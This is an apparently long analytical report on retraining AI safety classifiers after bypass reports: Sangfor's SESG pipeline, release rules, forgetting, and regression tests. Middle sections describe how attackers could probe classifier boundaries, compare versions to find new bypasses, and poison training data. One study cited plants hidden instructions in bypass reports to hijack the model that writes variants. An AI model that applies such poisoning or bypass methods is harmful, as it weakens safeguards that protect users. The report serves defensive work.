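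The system also checks the batch as a whole. A new technique must appear in all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm, and near-boundary examples must make up 20% to 30% of its harmless records. Anything that fails goes back to the generating models for repair. These checks depend on the same description that guided the generation, so they are unlikely to reveal a boundary that the staff drew in the wrong place.

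### Errors in one direction

A classifier may give the same verdict to most messages involving an unfamiliar threat, whether they are harmful or not. Sangfor's original version missed more than half of the harmful gambling messages but blocked two-thirds of the harmless role-play ones. Harmful and harmless gambling messages are both plainly worded, and harmful and harmless role-play messages share the same form, so a classifier that relies on wording or form cannot distinguish the harmful messages from the harmless ones.

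SESG therefore gives more weight to whichever side the deployed version gets wrong. It runs that version eight times on each new record, with some randomness, and calls the record hard if any verdict is wrong or if the average confidence is 0.8 or less. The confidence condition catches records that the classifier got right partly by luck.

It keeps all the hard records and some of the easy ones, so that the new version also practises what the old one did well. For the label that the old version handled worse, it keeps one easy record for every four hard ones. For the other label, it keeps one for every two. The totals that Ming and colleagues give for the role-play round imply roughly these numbers:

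| Label | Hard records, all kept | Easy records kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, which the old version handled worse | 1,104 | 276 | 1,380 |
| Harmful | 570 | 285 | 855 |
| Both | 1,674 | 561 | 2,235 |

Training on the hard records alone worked badly. On gambling, it gave an F1 of 90.06, compared with 98.61 for SESG's mixture and 94.00 when the two rates were swapped. On role-play, the paper lists an F1 of 89.37 for hard records alone, but this looks like a copying error because it is identical to the recall listed beside it. The F1 calculated from the listed recall and false positive rate is 93.6, which makes the drop about five points instead of nine.

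It is less clear that SESG needs to discard any easy records. On role-play, training on all 4,000 records gave an F1 of 98.46, compared with 98.44 for the selection. The selection did better on gambling, 98.61 against 97.32, but the gap is nine of 756 test messages and could be due to chance. Discarding records also shortens training only slightly. SESG apparently reuses the original 200,000 records in every round, so leaving out 1,200 to 2,000 new ones shrinks the training set by at most about 1%.

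### Retraining and the release rule

Sangfor starts each round from the base model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trains all its weights on the records retained from every round so far. In one of the paper's equations, training starts from the deployed version, but in the detailed description and the discussion of results, it starts from the base model. If a new version turns out badly, Sangfor can discard it, and nothing it learned carries over to the next.

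SESG then tests the new version and applies a fixed rule:

| Test result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data; after a second failure, hand the threat to the staff |
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Run a corrective stage of reinforcement learning and test again |

The corrective stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The classifier answers each prompt eight times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scoring penalises missed harm more heavily than wrong blocks and gives extra weight to messages that the classifier often gets wrong.

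Two of the six rounds needed this stage. It raised the F1 on role-play from 93.46 to 98.44 and also raised the scores on all four earlier threats, but the score on mathematical notation, which the guardrail had not yet been trained on, fell from 73.19 to 68.67.

A version of the guardrail can reach an F1 of 95 and still block many harmless messages. In the gambling test, a version that caught all 357 harmful messages could block 37 of the 399 harmless ones, or 9%, and still pass. A separate limit on the false positive rate would prevent this.

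The 5-point allowance also lets losses add up over several rounds, because SESG compares each version only with the one before it. The score on a threat could fall from 98 to 93, 88 and 83 in three rounds without breaking the rule. No decline in the published rounds was that large, but the score on classical Chinese fell three times in a row, from 96.65 to 96.11, 95.56 and 95.23, before recovering. Sangfor could prevent a slow decline by comparing each version with the best earlier score. The rule also doesn't cover general safety benchmarks, so a new version could do much worse on them and still qualify for release.

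### Results of the six rounds

The table gives F1 scores on Sangfor's own test sets. The last column shows Ming and colleagues' results for AdaptiveGuard, the classifier with automatic updates that Yang and colleagues built.

| Threat, in order | Before its round | After its round | After all six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.59 |
| False territorial claims | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 18.80 |
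| Dangerous safety advice | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 70.05 |
| Gambling | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 86.35 |
| Role-play | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 94.49 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

The gains are too large to be due to chance variation in retraining, and the guardrail kept nearly all of them. The final version scored between 0.24 points lower and 3.01 points higher than the original on six public benchmarks of general safety. The team also repeated the six rounds with three other base models, the largest with eight billion parameters, and found much the same pattern. Before its updates, the largest model scored only 20.32 on territorial claims, so its size did not make up for the lack of training on the subject.

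The starting scores probably exaggerate how badly the guardrail performed in everyday use. Sangfor built the test sets from harmful messages the guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged, plus some harmless cases written by its staff. A random sample of traffic would contain many more easy messages. The team also doesn't describe using separate data to decide which versions to release. If it used the published test sets for this, the final scores will somewhat overstate the guardrail's performance.

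Some of the sets are small. The set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful messages and 56 harmless ones, so a score of 99.2 means two errors. A classifier that wrongly blocked 5% of such harmless messages would still have about a 6% chance of getting all 56 right.

Ming and colleagues also tested SESG on three published attacks it had not trained on. The final version's F1 scores were 94.03, 97.08 and 92.36. But these test sets contain no harmless messages, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100. The scores correspond to recall of about 89%, 94% and 86%. This is good evidence that the guardrail learned to detect more than Sangfor's own examples, though it still missed about one in seven attacks that used logical notation.

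The comparison with other companies' guardrails is less informative because Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the place where it operates. Eight open guardrails all scored below 28 on territorial claims, but if a guardrail's policy doesn't prohibit such claims, its low score isn't a failure to do what its developers intended.

### Speed and the threat that failed

Besides the staff's two hours, a round takes about five hours to generate the data, three to check and rebalance them, and six to train on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The total is 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage, compared with the 40 to 90 hours Sangfor needed by hand. The researchers say SESG reaches the same quality in about a fifth of the time, but that is true only in comparison with the slowest manual rounds, since even a 16-hour round takes 40% as long as a 40-hour one. The total excludes the time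 before anyone notices a failure and the review before a release.

Fifteen threats needed an update between April and June, and SESG produced a version that passed for 14 of them. Sangfor's staff had previously handled three or four a month. The published scores cover only the six updates that the team chose as representative, so outsiders can't tell how well the other eight worked.

The exception was an attack in a language with little text for training models. SESG failed twice, and the staff took over. The researchers attribute the failures to the generating models, which write poorly in such languages. More rounds with the same models would probably not have helped, because a checking model with the same weakness can't reliably spot bad examples. Maintainers may need fluent speakers to write the training data, which would bring back much of the delay SESG was meant to remove.

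### AdaptiveGuard's anomaly trigger

AdaptiveGuard has no human confirmation step. Yang and colleagues, two of whom work for the toll-road operator Transurban, based its update trigger on the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

Here f(x) is the model's internal representation of the prompt, μ is the average representation of a group of training prompts, and Σ describes how the representations usually vary. The distance gives more weight to differences from the average in directions where the training prompts vary little. AdaptiveGuard calculates the distance to the safe group and to the unsafe group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The best threshold in the tests was again the 99th percentile of the training data.

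The researchers tested the trigger on 1,050 prompts that used ten bypass techniques, such as Base64 encoding and translation into Zulu, and on 954 ordinary English prompts. It detected 95.5% of the bypasses, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were bypasses. They then tested the updates only on bypasses that the trigger had caught, so the fast adaptation they reported doesn't apply to attacks the trigger misses.

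The ordinary prompts included no harmless messages in Base64 or Zulu, so a trigger that flagged everything in an unusual form would do well on this test. So would an updated classifier that blocked every message in Zulu. On a real service, a harmless message in Zulu could set off an update that made the classifier more likely to block other Zulu speakers' messages.

Ming and colleagues found the opposite problem with territorial claims and dangerous safety advice. Messages on these subjects looked ordinary, so they never set off the trigger and AdaptiveGuard never learned from them. Its score of 18.80 on territorial claims is therefore its score without an update. Gambling messages are also plainly worded but did set off the trigger, so it is hard to predict which new subjects the trigger will miss.

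The trigger flagged only 20% to 60% of the batch for the four threats that activated it. Ming and colleagues still let AdaptiveGuard train on all of SESG's data for those threats, which should have helped it. AdaptiveGuard nevertheless scored lower than SESG on Sangfor's test sets, but slightly higher on a published role-play attack (98.85 against 97.08).

### Forgetting

Sangfor starts each training round from the base model to avoid forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new data. AdaptiveGuard instead continues from its current version with LoRA. Yang and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more of the old abilities than updating all the weights, with a median F1 of 85% against 80% on ordinary prompts.

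Of the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 were harmful, so a classifier that blocked all 954 would have an F1 of 80.3%, if harmful is the positive class. Full fine-tuning may therefore have produced a classifier that blocks nearly everything, and the LoRA version scored only about five points above that baseline. The updates used only harmful prompts, which would push a classifier toward blocking more.

Yang and colleagues also updated one model on all ten techniques in turn and reported that it blocked every test attack. They describe testing each technique after its own update, so the result doesn't show whether the model still blocked the first technique after learning the tenth.

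Developers can limit forgetting by updating only some of the weights, as LoRA does, or by penalising changes to weights that matter for old tasks. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) points out that neither method has a formal guarantee. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training data, which is called replay. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether such methods preserve safety than to whether they preserve ordinary skills.

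The choice of old examples can matter a great deal. Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, trained a language model to resist a series of prompt injections, which are instructions planted in its input to hijack it. They updated the main model instead of a separate classifier and stored only 60 old examples for replay. To measure forgetting, they used backward transfer:

BWT = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ (m_T,j − m_j,j)

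The sum covers all T attacks except the last. For attack j, m_j,j is the share of attempts that the model resisted just after training on that attack, and m_T,j is the share it resisted at the end. A negative result indicates forgetting, meaning that the model's resistance to these attacks fell on average.

Attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time after training that mostly replayed the examples the model handled worst, compared with 16.3% after random replay. Backward transfer was slightly positive in both cases, at 0.028 and 0.003. It would have been a poor guide on its own, because a model that never learned to resist an attack has little to forget. The training method mattered even more. The model forgot nothing on average with GRPO, but lost 23 percentage points on earlier attacks with direct preference optimization, another common method.

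The same calculation with Sangfor's F1 scores gives an average loss of 0.25 points over the first five threats. Replaying everything from every round worked well here, though the record covers only six rounds.

Keeping all the old data isn't always possible. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) lists storage, privacy and the fidelity of the replayed data as limits on replay. Privacy is a problem for Sangfor because its pool of labelled requests comes partly from customer traffic. If a customer demands deletion, Sangfor may have to remove that customer's messages from the pool and retrain, and the records generated from those messages could be hard to trace.

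Without replay, even a small update can make a classifier refuse many more harmless requests. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two classifiers on a small collection of attacks and an equal number of similar harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a public set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 56.9% to 94.1% for a classifier built on Qwen3-8B and from 18.7% to 85.1% for Llama Guard 3. Neither LoRA nor the paired examples prevented these increases, which suggests that Sangfor's 200,000 older records were a major reason its guardrail stayed stable.

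Choi and colleagues also tried storing the lessons outside the classifier's weights. Each entry in their system's memory describes an attack, the conditions for blocking it and the similar harmless requests that the classifier should allow. This memory reduced the Qwen3-8B classifier's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard to 33.5%. When the researchers withheld one type of attack and then let the system update its memory from it during use, the system wrongly refused about 4% to 5% of harmless requests, compared with 18% to 20% for the fine-tuned classifier. But it missed 12.7% of the attacks, while the fine-tuned classifier missed 0.9%. The full system took about 13 seconds per request on the researchers' hardware, which is too slow for most chatbots, though a lighter version took 2.3 seconds.

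Full retraining also takes computing power and time. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* calls retraining a general guardrail for every new threat prohibitive and proposes sending requests to specialised guardrails instead. For a classifier as small as Sangfor's, the computation looks manageable, at about 48 processor-hours per round before any corrective stage. A model with eight billion parameters would need several times more. The delay may matter more than the computation, because an attacker can use a serious bypass many times in 16 hours. Maintainers may therefore still need a temporary rule or memory entry.

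## How attackers can exploit the reporting process, and how to limit it

Attackers can file bypass reports to learn from the replies or to corrupt the training data, but both Sangfor's engineers and Peng et al. designed their updates assuming that reporters want the classifier to improve. Attackers who file no reports may still gain by stealing other people's or by working out from an update what the maintainers repaired. Maintainers can limit all of these attacks, but most of the countermeasures delay repairs or make the process harder for honest reporters.

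### Replies to reporters

An attacker needs only an account and a plausible report to learn from replies. If the maintainers answer that a request fell inside the safety margin, the attacker knows roughly where the boundary lies. More detailed replies reveal more about its location. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of places where the boundary might be, so narrowing 1,000 places down to one takes about ten answers. A classifier score with two decimals could cut the 1,000 to about ten in one reply.

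*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which draws on Google's defences against abuse, describes underground services that criminals pay to test malicious files against antivirus software. Bursztein advises defenders to give attackers minimal feedback, delay it as much as possible, and avoid returning confidence values or detailed error codes.

A chatbot already reveals a good deal, however. Fable 5, for instance, notifies users when its classifiers block a request. A reply from the maintainers adds risk only if it contains something the product doesn't show, so they can decide separately about each piece of information:

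| Information | Why an honest reporter wants it | What an attacker could learn | Reasonable practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt, with an ID | To know that the report arrived | Almost nothing | Send at once to everyone |
| Whether it is a duplicate | To stop working on it | That the maintainers know the technique and may soon repair it | Send after triage |
| Severity | To understand or contest the payment | Which results are worth pursuing | Give the level but not the score on each axis |
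| Classifier score | To compare variants | How close each variant is to the boundary | Give only to trusted testers |
| Date of the repair | To plan a publication | How long the bypass will keep working | Give a broad period, or notice afterwards |

A researcher who gets only a coarse reply, such as "not accepted", can't tell whether the maintainers failed to reproduce the bypass or thought the answer harmless, and so can't supply what was missing. Parsons considers promptly explaining delays, validity and severity essential for keeping researchers engaged. He also quotes the NCSC's suggestion of a hybrid programme, in which anyone may take part but trusted testers get extra access. Maintainers could also give those testers fuller answers.

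Limiting how many reports one account can file slows probing. But according to Bursztein, the industry's use of such limits has helped create a black market in accounts and IP addresses, so a determined attacker can get around them by buying more of both.

### The store of reports

A report with enough detail for maintainers to reproduce a bypass also has enough for a criminal to use it. It contains the exact input, the settings, the success rate and often the harmful answer. After triage it also has a severity grade, so a thief would know which bypasses to try first. Proliferation adds variants of each reported technique, so twenty techniques with 1,000 variants each become 20,000 inputs. To get the reports and variants, an attacker would need the account of a maintainer, a contractor or someone at the company that runs the bounty platform.

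Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that bad actors could use a powerful bypass to collect dangerous information from every affected model before developers fix it. A fix reduces this danger but doesn't end it, because retrained classifiers still miss some variants, maintainers leave some minor bypasses unfixed, and the same technique may work on another company's model.

A classifier that retrieves stored examples needs readable bypasses on the servers that handle live traffic, but maintainers who retrain the classifier instead can keep the reports on a separate system with fewer users.

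They can also store the input and the answer from each report separately, so that one stolen account exposes only one of them. The expert who grades an answer about chemistry doesn't need the input that produced it, and the engineer who generates variants of the input doesn't need the answer.

The risk of a compromise rises with the number of accounts that have access. If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise that year is about 10% with ten accounts and 45% with sixty. But restricting access also leaves fewer people who might notice a bad training example. Peng and colleagues found one such example among their generated bypasses, a request for a device to warn neighbours.

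### Comparing versions of a classifier

Attackers have long compared software before and after a security update to find the flaw it fixed, which they can then exploit on computers that haven't been updated. They could do something similar with a classifier by submitting the same requests before and after an update and noting which verdicts changed. If the newly blocked requests share a technique, someone has probably reported it, and it may still work elsewhere. If a request that the old version blocked now gets through, the attacker has a new bypass.

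Sangfor's update against false territorial claims is an example of the second problem. It lowered the guardrail's recall on attacks in logical notation from about 64% to 55%, so roughly nine more of every hundred such attacks got through.

Classifiers that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, are the most exposed because an attacker can run the old and new versions privately and compare their exact scores. With a hosted classifier, the attacker usually sees only verdicts, and a large batch of suspicious requests may get the account closed. It is unclear how often attackers compare versions.

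Maintainers can make a repair harder to trace by releasing it together with other repairs and routine changes, but this delays it. With weekly releases, a finished repair waits three and a half days on average, so a bypass that people use 200 times a day would get another 700 uses. That may be acceptable for invitations to betting nights, but not for help with a biological weapon. Temporary text rules are the easiest repairs to trace, because they take effect within minutes of a report and block the reported wording while close variants still work.

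In 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described a way to hide a repair without postponing it. They divide the contest with an attacker into four phases:

1. The attack runs unnoticed.
2. The defender has detected it and is preparing a response.
3. The response works, and the attacker hasn't yet realised.
4. The attacker looks for a way around it.

The defender wants to shorten phases 1 and 2 and lengthen the other two. Facebook therefore responded quickly but hid the effect of its response. The user of a suspected phishing account could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not. Stein and colleagues strongly opposed waiting for a better classifier. In their example, a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000.

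This trick is hard to apply to a chatbot because the attacker reads the answer. The operator would have to replace a blocked answer with a plausible but useless one, and a chemist whose harmless question the classifier blocked by mistake would unknowingly receive false information.

Another of Facebook's methods applies better to language model classifiers. Stein and colleagues preferred to detect features that were hard for the attacker to change, such as IP addresses, rather than wording. An attacker who discovers that a rule blocks one phrase can replace it in seconds, but gains much less from discovering that a retrained classifier recognises the whole technique.

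### How a false report multiplies

Attackers can also try to change the classifier itself by submitting false or slanted reports, a practice called poisoning. They may want it to block harmless content, such as any message that mentions a competitor, or to let harmful content through. Because proliferation turns a few reports into a large training set, it also multiplies the false ones:

| Method | Reports or examples | Training examples from them | Examples from one false report |
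|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, with one example per technique | 6 | About 6,000 | About 1,000 |
| Sangfor, if every example had an equal share | 30 | About 4,000 | About 133 |
| A 2026 poisoning experiment | 900 | 3,000 | About 3 |

In the first row, one false report would supply a sixth of the bypasses in the training set. A false report has the most influence when there are few genuine ones, as is usually the case when a technique is new.

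The figure for Sangfor is only an illustration, because Ming and colleagues use a language model to turn examples of a new technique into rewriting rules. The model might ignore one odd example, or it might turn that example into a rule and apply it across much of the batch.

### Poisoned spam filters

Spam filters faced this problem long before language models did. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learned from its users' mail. Their simulated attacker could only send emails that the victim would correctly label as spam. When these emails made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email, and the researchers considered it unusable.

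Another attack was designed to suppress one particular email, such as a rival's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the email's words could change how the filter classified it 60% of the time, though this took hundreds of messages.

Spammers have tried poisoning. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Gmail faced at least four large campaigns in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", according to Bursztein. He doesn't say how much damage the campaigns did. He also describes people using feedback against legitimate content. For example, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. Operators of reporting channels for widely used chatbots should expect similar campaigns.

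### Poisoned bypass reports

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on language-model classifiers, by attacking Peng and colleagues' method. It assumes an attacker who can submit bypass reports but can't alter labels or harmless training examples. A judge model had to classify each report as still harmful and still pursuing its original aim. The poisoned reports passed because they contained real bypasses, but they also contained hidden instructions that hijacked the language model writing the variants. A maintainer who reran such a report would see only a valid bypass.

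Eighteen poisoned reports out of 900 supplied about 1% of the 6,000 training examples. The researchers trained Llama Guard 4, a classifier with 12 billion parameters, on several such sets:

| What the attacker wanted | Result with poisoning | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Block multiple-choice questions | 100% blocked | About 0% without poisoning |
| Block questions about professional law | 98% blocked | Near 0% without poisoning |
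| Block requests that mention ChatGPT | At least 95% blocked | Under 20% for requests that mention Claude |
| Allow harmful requests that contain a chosen theme | 87% allowed | 6% without poisoning |

With a different theme, the classifier allowed 96% of the harmful requests. This is the most worrying result because the attacker could only add examples labelled harmful, which a maintainer might reasonably expect to make a classifier too strict at worst.

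Narrow attacks are also hard to notice. When the researchers targeted five academic subjects in turn, the classifier blocked 78% of harmless questions on the target subject on average, but under 5% on other subjects. A broader attack on ordinary requests also worked with 1% of the training data poisoned, but it was much easier to notice because the classifier blocked up to 88% of harmless requests, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% without poisoning. Maintainers would probably not release that version, but the attacker would still have ruined an update.

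Huang and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, a language model inspected every report before proliferation. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would have to submit about 175 poisoned reports to get 18 through, and the 157 flagged reports should attract attention. The second defence, cleaning the flagged reports, worked badly. The software deleted everything in 35% of them and left traces of the planted text in 56%.

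The other defence was to generate the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. This cut the share of blocked law questions from 98% to 0%. But the planted instructions were fixed and handwritten, and the researchers note that stronger attacks have beaten this model in other studies.

A simpler check, reading a random sample of the generated bypasses, might also have worked. The poisoned training examples were harmless texts, such as exam questions, labelled as bypasses. If 54 of 3,000 generated bypasses are like this, a person who reads 200 at random has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one. Confirming that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model, as Sharma and colleagues advise, should also expose them, since an exam question gets a harmless answer. An attacker who expected these checks would try to plant less obvious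 examples.

These results come from laboratory experiments in which nobody read the reports. Huang and colleagues document no such attack on a working reporting channel, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried one. Developers publish so little about the reports they receive that outsiders might not hear of an attempt.

### Poisoning through votes

Attackers can abuse user ratings more easily than bypass reports, because they can submit a rating without having a working bypass. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier with a public page where users can test it and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which the developers use to improve the data and the model. These ratings are an easy way to find errors that the developers would otherwise miss, but the developers need to check them before using them as training labels.

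*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much damage votes can do to a chat model that trains on them. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers but couldn't write the answers. Given two options, a model trained on 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones chose the false financial news 73% of the time, up from 34%. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share, apparently because ordinary votes on other subjects did little to cancel them.

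The effect was usually much weaker when the model answered in its own words. In one test, half of 10,000 votes were malicious, but the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers after 200 malicious votes out of 2,000. The two-option test may be the closer comparison for a classifier, which also chooses among fixed options. However, Hillel and colleagues tested only small chat models.

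### Limiting false reports

Given their finding about numbers, limiting each reporter to a fixed number of examples is safer than limiting them to a percentage of the training data. In a set of 10,000, a 1% limit still allows 100 examples from one person. Bursztein suggests either limiting how many examples each user can contribute or giving each further example less weight. If every report counts half as much as the one before, a hundred reports from one person together count for less than two full-weight reports.

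Caps don't stop someone with many accounts, so Facebook also considered each reporter's reputation. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, and a newcomer may well have the most serious bypass. Maintainers can avoid most of the harm by reading every serious report, whoever sent it, and using reputation to decide how thoroughly to check a report before training on it.

Independent corroboration is harder to fake. Facebook concluded that malware had infected a user's device when its classifier found many of the user's messages suspicious and many of the user's friends marked them as spam. An unrelated reporter or past traffic could corroborate a reported bypass. But requiring a second source before every repair would be dangerous, because that source might not appear until someone had used the bypass to do harm.

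Human confirmation is the better safeguard for a serious report from a single source. At Sangfor, it is part of about two hours of staff work per round, which is little compared with the damage from a bad update. Suppose members of a rival club report forty of a school's raffle announcements to the hobby forum as betting nights. With 200 variants of each, the filter would be trained on 8,000 examples to block raffles. A moderator who read three of the announcements would stop this.

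People can't read thousands of ratings a day, but they can use the ratings to choose which cases to read. This follows Bursztein's advice never to link feedback directly to a penalty. He also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it, because attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get them punished. If false reports seem to favour one company, maintainers should keep the reports out of the training data without accusing the company.

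A moderator may not notice that a set of true reports is skewed, for example that all of them are in Zulu. Maintainers add harmless examples in the same form as the reports to reduce ordinary false positives, and these examples also give some protection against skewed reports.

Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring each example's effect on the filter instead of judging its content. They trained the filter with and without each suspect email and rejected the email if including it made the filter's results much worse. In a small test, this method caught every email from the broad attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The method failed against the attack on a single future email because the test messages didn't include that email.

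The method is also slow for larger models. Each round of training takes Sangfor six hours, so testing 30 examples one at a time would take 180 hours. Maintainers could test examples in groups or use a smaller trial classifier, though with a smaller one they might miss effects that appear only in the full classifier.

### Secrecy and openness

Secrecy towards reporters can backfire. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many researchers publish their bypasses on the social network X instead of signing a non-disclosure agreement. Attackers then learn of the bypass at the same time as the maintainers, which does more harm than sending one researcher a detailed reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite an independent researcher's recent publication of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to companies that threaten researchers or break promises to them.

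Companies may also have legal reasons to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned that a developer might avoid documenting a risk because the record could help someone sue it for negligence. Researchers have legal worries too, because trying to obtain harmful answers usually breaks a product's terms of use. HackerOne (2026) told the British government that legal uncertainty can slow responsible research, and recommended "safe harbour" terms that authorise good-faith testing. The concern is plausible, though HackerOne sells bounty programmes and would benefit from more testing.

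The case for sharing between developers is even stronger, because a bypass found on one company's model often works on others, and their developers can't fix a bypass they don't know about. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange this information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use it. Their proposed clearing house would also notify governments and set an embargo to give developers time to fix the bypass.

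When developers share reported bypasses, a leak from a clearing house could expose unrepaired bypasses of several companies' models, and a poisoned dataset could damage all the classifiers trained on it. Developers can reduce the risk from poisoning by exchanging the original reports, then generating and checking their own variants. They would also provide some of the corroboration that a single company lacks by separately trying to reproduce each bypass.

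Much of the conflict is about how long secrecy should last and what it should cover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements should protect full prompts and harmful answers, but they want researchers to be free to inform governments and other affected developers, and to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. In software security, such periods typically lasted a few months. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 is already close to this, since researchers may report a bypass to other companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

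Someone may be able to recreate a simple technique from a general description, so the first company's fix is a poor time to end an embargo if other companies' models are still vulnerable. The right date also depends on how much harm the bypass could cause. Sangfor published nine test sets that include harmful messages its older guardrail had missed. Other developers can use them to find the same weaknesses, and attackers can use them to look for guardrails that haven't been fixed. Publishing is probably worth that risk for invitations to gamble, but it would not be for a universal bypass that gives detailed help with biological weapons.

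## Testing an update for regressions

The first repair to the hobby forum's filter caught most of the betting euphemisms but also blocked a school tombola that the old version had allowed. New errors like this are regressions, and maintainers can't reliably guess where they will appear. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs in a language model's behaviour that would predict which correctly answered questions its next version would get wrong, and found none that worked across all the updates. Maintainers therefore have to run both versions on stored requests whose correct verdicts they know.

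### Standing test sets

One test set should contain every bypass the maintainers have closed, because a later update can reopen them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip, in which the new model fails to withstand an attack that the old one withstood. If the maintainers trained on the reported example, blocking it again is weak evidence that the bypass is still closed, so the set should also include some variants of each bypass that were kept out of training.

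Another set should be a random sample of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. Their classifiers refused 19 more of those conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. With a count that small, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

A random sample contains few requests close to the boundary. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested harmless chemistry questions, some from ordinary chats and some from science exams, and found a more noticeable increase in wrong refusals on these. Maintainers can build a set of near-boundary requests from their written policy. For example, Anthropic lists cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block, including log analysis, reverse engineering of malware and questions about historical vulnerabilities. Several requests for each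 item would make a good set. Maintainers should label requests inside the safety margin separately, so that they don't mistake a deliberate block for a regression.

Test results on harmful and harmless prompts are informative only when read together. In an experiment in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a classifier for text and images blocked 99 of 100 harmful prompts, but it also blocked more than three-quarters of the harmless prompts that the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

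The maintainers should also break down the results by language, subject and user group, because an average can hide a large problem in one of them. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models refused 16.3% of harmless questions near the boundary of hate and discrimination, but only 2.5% of those near unethical behaviour. Small groups need extra examples. If 1% of a 5,000-request sample is in Zulu, that is 50 requests, and a classifier that wrongly blocks 5% of Zulu requests would have about an 8% chance of blocking none of the 50. Maintainers can collect several hundred Zulu requests and give them less weight when calculating the overall rate. An operator rarely knows its users' occupations, but can often use the product or the business customer as a rough substitute.

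### Comparing the versions item by item

Suppose the maintainers run both versions on 10,000 harmless requests. The old version blocks 50 and the new one 55, which looks like almost no change. The individual verdicts tell a different story:

| | New version allows | New version blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version allows | 9,920 | 30 |
| Old version blocks | 25 | 25 |

The update unblocks 25 requests but blocks 30 others that used to work. The people who sent those 30 will notice, and for them the improvement for other users won't make up for the new blocks.

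Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, studied this problem in image recognition. They call an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip, and measure

negative flip rate = negative flips ÷ all items tested

Here the rate is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3%. *No Universal Signal* instead divides by the number of items the old model got right. The two definitions give nearly the same rate in this example, but the rates diverge on a test set where the old model did badly.

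Retraining causes negative flips even when the training data stays the same. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were new mistakes, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of the images. Sangfor retrains from the base model in every round, so some of its flips are probably unrelated to the reported threat. Maintainers can estimate how many by retraining the old version on its old data and counting the flips between the two copies.

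Developers can also train the new model to make fewer negative flips, which are errors on inputs the old model got right. Yan and colleagues added a training penalty whenever the new model's output departed from the old model's on an image the old model had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate barely changed. It is less clear whether this works as well on safety classifiers, though *MUSCLE* (2024) addresses the same concern in updates to language models.

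### Is the difference more than chance?

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, helps to decide whether one version is really worse. It ignores the 9,945 requests on which the versions agree and looks only at the 55 changed verdicts. If the update had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. With b newly blocked and c newly allowed requests, the usual statistic is

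χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (|30 − 25| − 1)² ÷ 55 = 0.29

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 59% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the overall false positive rate has risen. With 55 changed verdicts, the split would have to reach 36 to 19 for this probability to fall below the customary 5%. When only a few verdicts have changed, maintainers should calculate the exact binomial probability instead of using this formula.

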